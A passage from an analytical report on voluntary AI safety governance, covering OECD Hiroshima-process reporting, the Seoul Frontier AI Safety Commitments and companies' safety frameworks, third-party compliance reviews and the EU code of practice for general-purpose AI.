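Microsoft's answer on identifying risks illustrates the first complaint, though it is far from the worst case. After several paragraphs on existing practice, the company wrote that it was "integrating more advanced adversarial techniques" and planned to improve its evaluators. A careful reader can tell that the improved evaluators did not exist yet, but it is less clear whether any of the new techniques were in use. If a report has no phrase like Microsoft's "looking ahead" to mark the shift from existing practice to plans, even a careful reader would have to guess which is which.

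The wording of the questions is partly to blame. Many asked "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to reply that they did. On privacy, for example, they generally confirmed that they had policies but gave little detail on how they keep personal information out of training data or a model's answers. The OECD also did not make clear whether a report should cover a company or its models. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use).

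Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of large general models relied heavily in their reports on links to their own policies and safety frameworks, but were vague about how these work in practice. Small firms without such documents often answered more directly, at least about their technical work. They said less about governance, and some used the report as an advertisement.

The OECD drew more favourable conclusions from much the same material. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025), a working paper published in September, covers the 20 reports published by then. The OECD said that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole.

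Nobody had verified the reports, so these findings describe only what companies wrote. Large firms have staff to write long answers, while a small firm that tests its product well may describe the work in two lines. The OECD also designed the questionnaire and wants more companies to fill it in, which gives it a reason to be polite about the responses. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) instead emphasised how widely the reports varied and attributed this partly to the questionnaire's lack of structure.

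### Did reporting change the companies?

The main effect claimed for the code is that filling in the questionnaire made departments within a company talk to each other. This claim comes largely from Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a University of Tokyo working paper. In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff at 11 of the 19 organisations that had reported by then. Seven were Japanese companies, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews were online and anonymous, and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report.

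The interviewees wrote for five audiences. Some wrote for international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, to show that they were aligned with emerging global norms. Others wrote for their own governments and hoped to influence regulation. Companies that sell to other businesses wanted to give clients the details they need when choosing a supplier. Some companies wrote for the general public, including shareholders and job-seeking students. The fifth audience was the company's own staff. Many interviewees said that compiling the answers had brought departments together, prompted them to reflect on their practices and built a shared sense of responsibility.

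This is plausible, because no single department can answer a questionnaire that covers security, copyright, research and staff training. Several Japanese companies also complained that explaining the exercise to the relevant departments and coordinating them had been a significant challenge. Companies have little reason to invent such a complaint, so it is better evidence of some coordination than praise is.

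Still, the interviewees were mostly judging the value of their own work. Eight organisations did not take part, some because they never answered the invitation. One of them was Anthropic, whose report mainly pointed to its website and so probably required little coordination between departments. Some of the 11 organisations that did take part said they had mostly rearranged information that was already public. The interviews may therefore overstate how common the benefit was. They also took place within weeks of the first reports, too early to show whether the new contacts between departments lasted.

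Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents who had submitted a report whether the process had helped change their organisation's policies, with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers. Their published findings conclude that reporting can help a company clarify responsibilities and find gaps, but do not include a count of the replies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which has promoted the Hiroshima process from the start, likewise repeats the benefits that participants reported.

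Better coordination would be a modest effect in any case. Staff who understand their company's safety policies may notice a problem sooner, but neither study examined whether any company tested its models more thoroughly or held back a risky release after reporting.

Companies also hoped for a better reputation. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to their survey from people they had reached through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Respondents probably knew more about AI governance than most customers or investors do, so a report to the OECD can't have done much for a company's public image. One of the Tokyo interviewees suggested that this could change, and that companies would be strongly motivated to report if institutional investors came to value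 the reports.

### The objection to ranking

Scores would make the reports easier to use. In June 2025 Ema and colleagues invited the interviewees and Japanese officials to a meeting at the University of Tokyo and presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking of companies. Some participants objected strongly.

Opponents of scoring the reports argue that because reporting is voluntary, a company that expects a low score can stop reporting, and that those that continue will learn to write whatever earns points. Ema and colleagues largely accept this argument and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people start to aim for it. They would rather treat each report as a "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to other bodies. They also doubt that one scale could be fair to both a telecoms operator in Japan and a model developer in California.

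Scores based on the text of company reports can penalise candour. A company that admits it has no programme for detecting insider threats would score below one that offers a vague assurance, even if neither has such a programme. Such scores also reward good writing. For example, the Brennan Center gave Google two different ratings for the same promise under the Munich accord because one of Google's replies was more detailed.

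But the objection came from companies that would have been ranked, and some of them presumably expected to rank low. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They also point out that, without comparison, a company with excellent safety practices gets no more credit than one with mediocre practices and a well-written report. That removes one of the main reasons to report. The fear that companies would drop out is also untested, because nobody has published a ranking.

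The OECD could make the reports much more useful without scoring companies by asking whether each measure is in use, on trial or only planned, and since when. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies distinguish existing from planned measures, add some figures, and state which parts of a report outsiders have audited, who audited them and what they found. A company could still lie, but a specific lie is riskier than a vague answer. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments and large customers could favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts. Someone would then have to judge which reports are good, which would reopen the argument about ranking.

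### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting. Organisations from seven countries had tested it beforehand. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft contributed through an informal task force led by the OECD. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It is also simpler for small firms and covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

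The most useful change is that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. The OECD can therefore count answers where it previously had to write that "many organisations" did something. The OECD blog post *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 1 December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations in the latest round build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

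Six organisations that build or use agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks, a finding that would have been hard to extract from the essays of 2025. But the tick-box answers are still self-reported, and the OECD's current terms state that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit.

The OECD asked companies to submit reports by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review. It received 31 between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so a few may have arrived after the deadline. The OECD published all 31 on 2 October, and four more appeared in November. It has also announced that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will feed into a forthcoming analysis.

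Fifteen of the 31 organisations were reporting for the first time. Nine of them were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in 2025, and the increase is probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Cohere was also new. Most of the other newcomers are better known for using AI or building products with it than for developing large models. The second round therefore broadened participation, as the OECD had intended, but added little information about frontier AI development.

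Public pledges were a less reliable guide to which organisations would report than they had been in 2025. At the launch, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had reported. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Anthropic reported without being on the list.

Of the 25 organisations in the first round, 16 filed a new report in 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine had not done so by the end of November, when all their reports were more than a year old. Under the rules the OECD published during the pilot, companies had to report at least every twelve months and could lose their place on the HAIP Brand page if they did not. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it instead invited them to update their reports annually. Its public list still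 includes the nine old reports and does not mark them as out of date.

The OECD has also kept the old reports of the 16 companies that reported again, so outsiders can check whether the companies carried out their plans. For instance, Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it planned to offer "safety scorecards" based on its risk measurements. Readers can now check its 2026 report to see whether it has done so.

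## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. These commitments are easier to check than the promises in the White House commitments and the G7 code, because few of those promises have a deadline and an outsider can rarely tell whether a company has kept them.

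The sixteen were a more international group than the White House signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI and Minimax from China and Magic and Nvidia from the United States joined later. The UK government (2024) last added names to its official list on 7 February 2025, just before the summit.

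### What the companies promised

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an archive of AI policies, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain the main promises. Companies will:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close their models are to them;
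3. explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk down.

In the other four, companies promise to keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to them, tell the public how they are carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders play. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

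Each company chooses its own thresholds. These can be capability thresholds, the developers' term for levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger filters on its answers and tighter security for its weights.

Read literally, the commitments let a company rewrite its promise not to deploy without breaking the agreement. That promise is in paragraph IV, and an opening paragraph allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Only three broad outcomes are fixed, the first of which is just that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

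The commitments also cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. A company that has fallen behind could argue that it has no such models, so it has nothing to assess.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025) had nine more to analyse. The total was still twelve in early 2026, when SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, updated its study of the frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, sorts all twenty signatories:

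| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework published | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

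Eleven of the twenty signatories had a finished framework within about a month of the deadline. IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. IBM, Samsung and Inflection could all argue that they don't build frontier models.

That excuse is harder to accept from Mistral and Zhipu, which both present themselves as frontier developers. Neither had published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers supply frameworks to the EU AI Office, so it may have one that the public can't see, but that would still break its promise to publish.

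Counting published documents is a lenient test of compliance. In the week after the Paris summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept the commitments as written. Its examples included Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, even though it had published a framework on time.

Some companies have also published frameworks that they have not fully carried out. The 2026 index lists only Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks' safeguards into practice. Anthropic's listing, at least, is based on the company's own answer to a survey. The index describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, two years after Seoul.

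### The Chinese companies

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute considers it more transparent than other Chinese developers. But the institute's panel criticised Chinese companies for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance, which one reviewer called "complete passivity".

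Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 they joined Baidu, ByteDance and thirteen others in signing a separate Chinese pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that these companies agreed to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, red-team them, and repair flaws promptly. These promises resemble those made at the White House, but they leave out the central idea of the Seoul text, that a company should decide in advance how much danger would make it stop.

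An updated version of the pledge, released in July 2025, was somewhat closer to the Seoul text. It called on companies to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this phrase as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but it is vague. Five companies that had not signed in December signed the new version. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

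In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a fuller Chinese framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict further work or cancel a release.

Chinese developers may see less need for a voluntary framework because they already face binding rules. Since August 2023, they have had to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mostly concern content and security rather than catastrophes, and recommend that regulators require frameworks like those promised in Seoul.

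### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI, grades the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, reducing them through security and other safeguards, and governing the whole process. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and vague promises such as "we may consider" earn less than firm ones.

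| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
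| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

One criterion in the analysis dimension, for example, requires a company to state clearly the maximum risk it is willing to accept in each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A description in words is enough. Meta got 75% because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gave a figure, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure, but got 50% because it set no limit for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

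xAI's figure also leaves out how likely such a disaster would have to be before the company considered the risk too high. A separate criterion asks for risk tolerance in terms of both severity and probability, and no company scored above 10% on it.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling, and it is 54% in their detailed results but 51% in the abstract. The figures differ because the summary gives the ceiling for the analysis dimension as 28%, which is OpenAI's own score, instead of 39%. With either figure, the typical company, which scored 18%, could roughly triple its score by adopting its competitors' practices.

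The criteria go well beyond what companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word. But some criteria overlap with the Seoul text, which calls for thresholds set with input from trusted outsiders, an explanation of how the company chose them, and enough clarity to tell whether a model has crossed one. Stelling and colleagues found almost no evidence that companies had sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Most frameworks also relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to a would-be attacker counts as meaningful.

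The study has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It graded only what companies wrote, and checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other assessments rank Google DeepMind well above Meta because they also consider research and published test results. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

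### Two disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had described the first release as experimental and said the model had gone through safety testing. In response to the letter, it said it was fulfilling its public commitments.

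The Seoul text supports part of each side's case. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and the text makes no exception for experimental releases. But Google said it had done the testing, and nobody has shown otherwise. Companies also promised to publish their models' capabilities and limits, but the text sets no deadline. Google could therefore be late by any sensible standard without clearly breaking its promise. People who used the model in those first weeks had to trust that it was safe, a situation public reporting is meant to prevent.

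The case against xAI is stronger. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published the following month, dropped them. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results.

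Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and a model card followed in August. This answers the charge that xAI did no testing, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds disappeared just after a model had passed them. If a draft isn't binding, as xAI could reasonably say, then the company had no framework at the February deadline and missed it by six months.

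### Rewriting the promise to stop

One of SaferAI's criteria directly tests the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop if safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50% on it. Of the four that scored 50%, OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models, in firmer language than it used about releasing them. Meta's promise applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

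By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new version, it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's.

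Anthropic's 2025 policy already had a similar exception. It allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if another company had developed equally dangerous capabilities without them, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further. According to the Future of Life Institute's panel, it replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

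This argument has some force. If a model that helps people make weapons is already freely available, withholding a similar one prevents little harm. A company that stops also loses revenue, staff and influence over its competitors, all of which it might have used to make AI safer.

Critics reply that the rule fails when everyone adopts it. Suppose three companies each promise to match the safeguards of the others. If the first cuts a test to save time, the second may do so too, and the third can then cite both to justify doing the same. All three become less safe even though each has followed its own policy. The institute's reviewers expected this kind of "race to the bottom", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues also warn that judging risk against competitors could weaken standards throughout the industry.

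The answer depends partly on whether a company is really following its competitors. A laboratory with the most capable model can't claim that someone else has already created the danger. The exception for risks that others have already created should therefore apply less often to Anthropic, which has often been at or near the front in 2026, than to a smaller company. But the argument about losing influence still applies fully to Anthropic, and it would justify continuing in almost any circumstances.

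The reviewers' judgement also deserves somewhat less weight because the Future of Life Institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its index tracks whether companies endorse a ban on developing superintelligence, so it was unlikely to approve of companies backing away from pausing. Its account of the direction of change is harder to dismiss, because the old and new versions of the frameworks are public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

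In Seoul, the companies promised to stop a dangerous model whatever anyone else did. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

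The Seoul procedure allows companies to make such changes if they give reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic both gave some. The changes are not always easy to identify. Anthropic alone has issued at least nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Stelling and colleagues argue that when companies don't publish a log of changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

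### Did the commitments cause the frameworks?

The Seoul commitments can't have caused the first three frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published them. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to much the same things: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards to match, and conditions for stopping. The governments were therefore largely asking the rest of the industry to copy these three companies.

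The timing is good evidence that the commitments led the other nine companies to adopt frameworks. Seventeen of the twenty signatories had no framework at the time of the Seoul summit. Nine of them had one by March 2025, and none of the remaining eight has published one since. A promise with a deadline explains this pattern better than the spread of an idea, which we would expect to have produced a few more frameworks after the deadline.

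Laws are a less likely cause of the first wave of frameworks, because California had not yet passed SB 53 and the EU had not finished its code of practice. But the EU AI Act was already in force, and some developers may have been preparing for it. Self-selection matters too, because companies willing to write a framework had more reason to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have no framework, but two companies working under Chinese rules are a poor comparison group.

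The law probably explains more of what has happened since. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching deadlines in Europe and the United States. Under California's law, a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. These laws give companies a reason to write longer frameworks, but also to avoid promises they might fail to keep.

The commitments probably led to several documents that would otherwise have been written later or not at all. It is much less certain whether those documents changed how companies build AI. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold the company to account.

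### Third-party compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own safety framework, as auditors do with internal policies in banking and aviation. The reviewer would turn the framework into a list of specific requirements, then examine internal records and technical systems and interview staff for evidence that the company meets each one.

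How well a reviewer can check a company's compliance depends on how the company has written its framework. Naver has promised to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold, and a reviewer could check that from dated test records. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so a reviewer could not find it in breach whether or not it sought that input.

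Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The big accounting firms have long experience with audits and confidential material but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI but have less of that experience, so the paper suggests pairing the two for a more ambitious review. At least one of its authors works for METR, which could gain business from this advice, but the reasoning seems sound.

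The paper's options range from a token exercise to a serious inspection. In the minimal version, an accounting firm would look at public documents and organisation charts, the company would announce only that a review had taken place, and a bad result would not delay any of the company's actions. Such a review could improve the company's reputation without the public learning anything about its conduct. In the "more ambitious" version, reviewers would return every year, read internal reports and interview staff. The company would publish the overall result and delay certain actions until it complied in a few key areas.

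Companies have some good reasons to hesitate over compliance reviews. Reviewers would see sensitive information and could misuse it. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviews also take up staff time. Employees may not speak freely if they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a quick release, and reviewers have an incentive to be lenient because the company pays them and can hire someone else next year.

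Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a framework from its adequacy, which is whether it would keep people safe if the company followed it. Even an honest compliance review would not assess adequacy. A company that deletes its thresholds, as xAI did, has fewer ways to fail such a review, and reviewers would need to compare the current framework with earlier versions to notice the deletion.

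By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, but no company appears to have published the results of one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still credited Anthropic with "commitments for third-party audits", not a completed audit. Its reviewers also found that almost no developer had had its safety evaluations independently checked, and that Google DeepMind had no internal or external mechanism for auditing its framework.

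## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Nobody could fine xAI for missing the Seoul deadline or deleting its thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. But the code sets out one way for developers to meet duties they already have under the EU AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for neglecting those duties.

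### The duties behind the code

EU lawmakers first planned to regulate only the uses of AI. According to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), they added rules on the underlying models after ChatGPT launched. These rules apply to providers, the companies that place a model on the European market, wherever they are headquartered.

Under Article 53 of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give the businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces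 these rules. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers then had a year to work with the AI Office before enforcement began. The Act as passed gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

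### What a company gains by signing

The code's main benefit for providers, as stated in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is that they "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55". To do so, a company must carry out the code's measures as well as sign it. Even then, the code's opening text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could in theory find a breach by a company that had carried out every measure, although it would have trouble explaining why after declaring the code adequate.

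Signing also affects how the Commission supervises a company. For signatories, it focuses on checking whether they follow the code. Other companies have to report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

Suppose two developers protect their model weights in different ways, and only one has signed the code. The signatory can show that it took the code's security measures. The other developer has to show what it did and persuade the AI Office that this was good enough. It may succeed, and its method may even be better, but the AI Office will still judge that method against the code.

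Signing the code may also lower a company's fine. The law, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code when it sets the amount. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, Article 101 doesn't guarantee a smaller fine, and the Commission might show little leniency to a company that promised a precaution and then skipped it.

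### The three chapters

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of providers with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The transparency chapter centres on a form in which the provider records details such as the model's design, training process and permitted uses. Some answers are for businesses that build products on the model, and others are for the AI Office if it requests them. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to adopt a copyright policy, collect only material they can lawfully access, and respect machine-readable signals that a website's owner doesn't want its content used for training. They also agree to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give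 rights holders a way to complain. The code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest. A developer that follows it for a new model will:

1. write a safety framework, or update its existing one, and give the AI Office a copy;
2. identify the risks, which always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model, and look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights;
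3. analyse each risk by testing the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as staff, and by estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be;
4. compare the results with limits it set in advance, leaving a margin for error, and decide whether the risk is acceptable;
5. add safeguards to the model and protect its weights from theft, and hold back the release if the remaining risk is still too high;
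6. send the AI Office a report by the time of release, containing the test results and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable;
7. monitor the model after release, report serious incidents, and update the report when the risks change.

Most of these steps also appear in the Seoul commitments, which share the weakness that each company chooses its own limits. The main addition is the report in step six, which gives an official with legal powers the full reasoning for each model and allows that official to ask for more. The Seoul signatories had to explain themselves only to the public, in whatever detail they chose.

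The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This is nearly the reverse of the G7 arrangement, in which anyone can read the company reports but nobody checks them. The EU code also relies heavily on what companies write about themselves. In a November 2026 letter, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

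### Signing, partly signing and refusing

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some small firms on the April list, such as Accexible, were missing by September. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed any part of the code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

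| Response | Example | Transparency and copyright duties | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signature | Google | Can rely on the code | Can rely on the code |
| Safety chapter only | xAI | Must prove compliance another way | Can rely on the code |
| Refusal | Meta | Must prove compliance another way | Must prove compliance another way |

Google signed the code without much enthusiasm. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. His concerns included departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. OpenAI has been more positive in public. Its head of policy for the region told Bertuzzi in 2026 that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the Act and its codes.

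xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety, in a statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). This is an odd choice if the aim was to avoid work, because the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three. But xAI had already drafted a safety framework for Seoul, so part of that work was under way. The copyright chapter would have meant promises about training data, which developers guard closely and over which rights holders have sued several of them.

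Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused to sign because the code created legal uncertainty for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis. Article 55 of the Act covers risk assessment in a few lines, while the code's safety chapter runs to dozens of pages, and any guidance that detailed will include steps that lawmakers never discussed. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the code must still follow the Act, which is vaguer.

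Meta may prefer vaguer obligations. Companies that sign the code accept a list of specific measures that an official can check one by one, while Meta can design its own measures and argue for them. Google made much the same complaints about the code as Meta, so the two companies seem to have disagreed mainly about whether an easier relationship with the regulator was worth the loss of freedom.

### How the text changed between drafts

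Thirteen independent experts wrote the code after consulting about a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished in July 2025, two months after the deadline in the Act.

The experts drafting the code shortened the list of risks that every company had to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but by March 2025 they had moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Civil society groups objected. The final version partly addresses their objection by requiring signatories to look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones and to consider fundamental rights when they do. Signatories still decide which of those further risks are serious enough to analyse.

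The copyright chapter also became less demanding. The March draft required companies that obtained training data from a supplier to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier had respected website owners' wishes when collecting it. The final version omits this requirement.

Both changes suited the developers, who also had better access to the experts than most participants. The Commission held separate workshops for model providers. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these companies had used their access to weaken the code, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak.

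This is good evidence that the companies had a chance to influence the text, but weaker evidence that their arguments caused particular changes. The experts received comments from all sides and may have had their own reasons for the changes, such as keeping the code within the scope of the Act. The companies also lost some arguments. Google had criticised the plans for outside testing as well as those for copyright, but the code still requires outside testing unless a developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The changes also failed to win over Meta, if that was one of their aims.

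### What companies have done since August 2025

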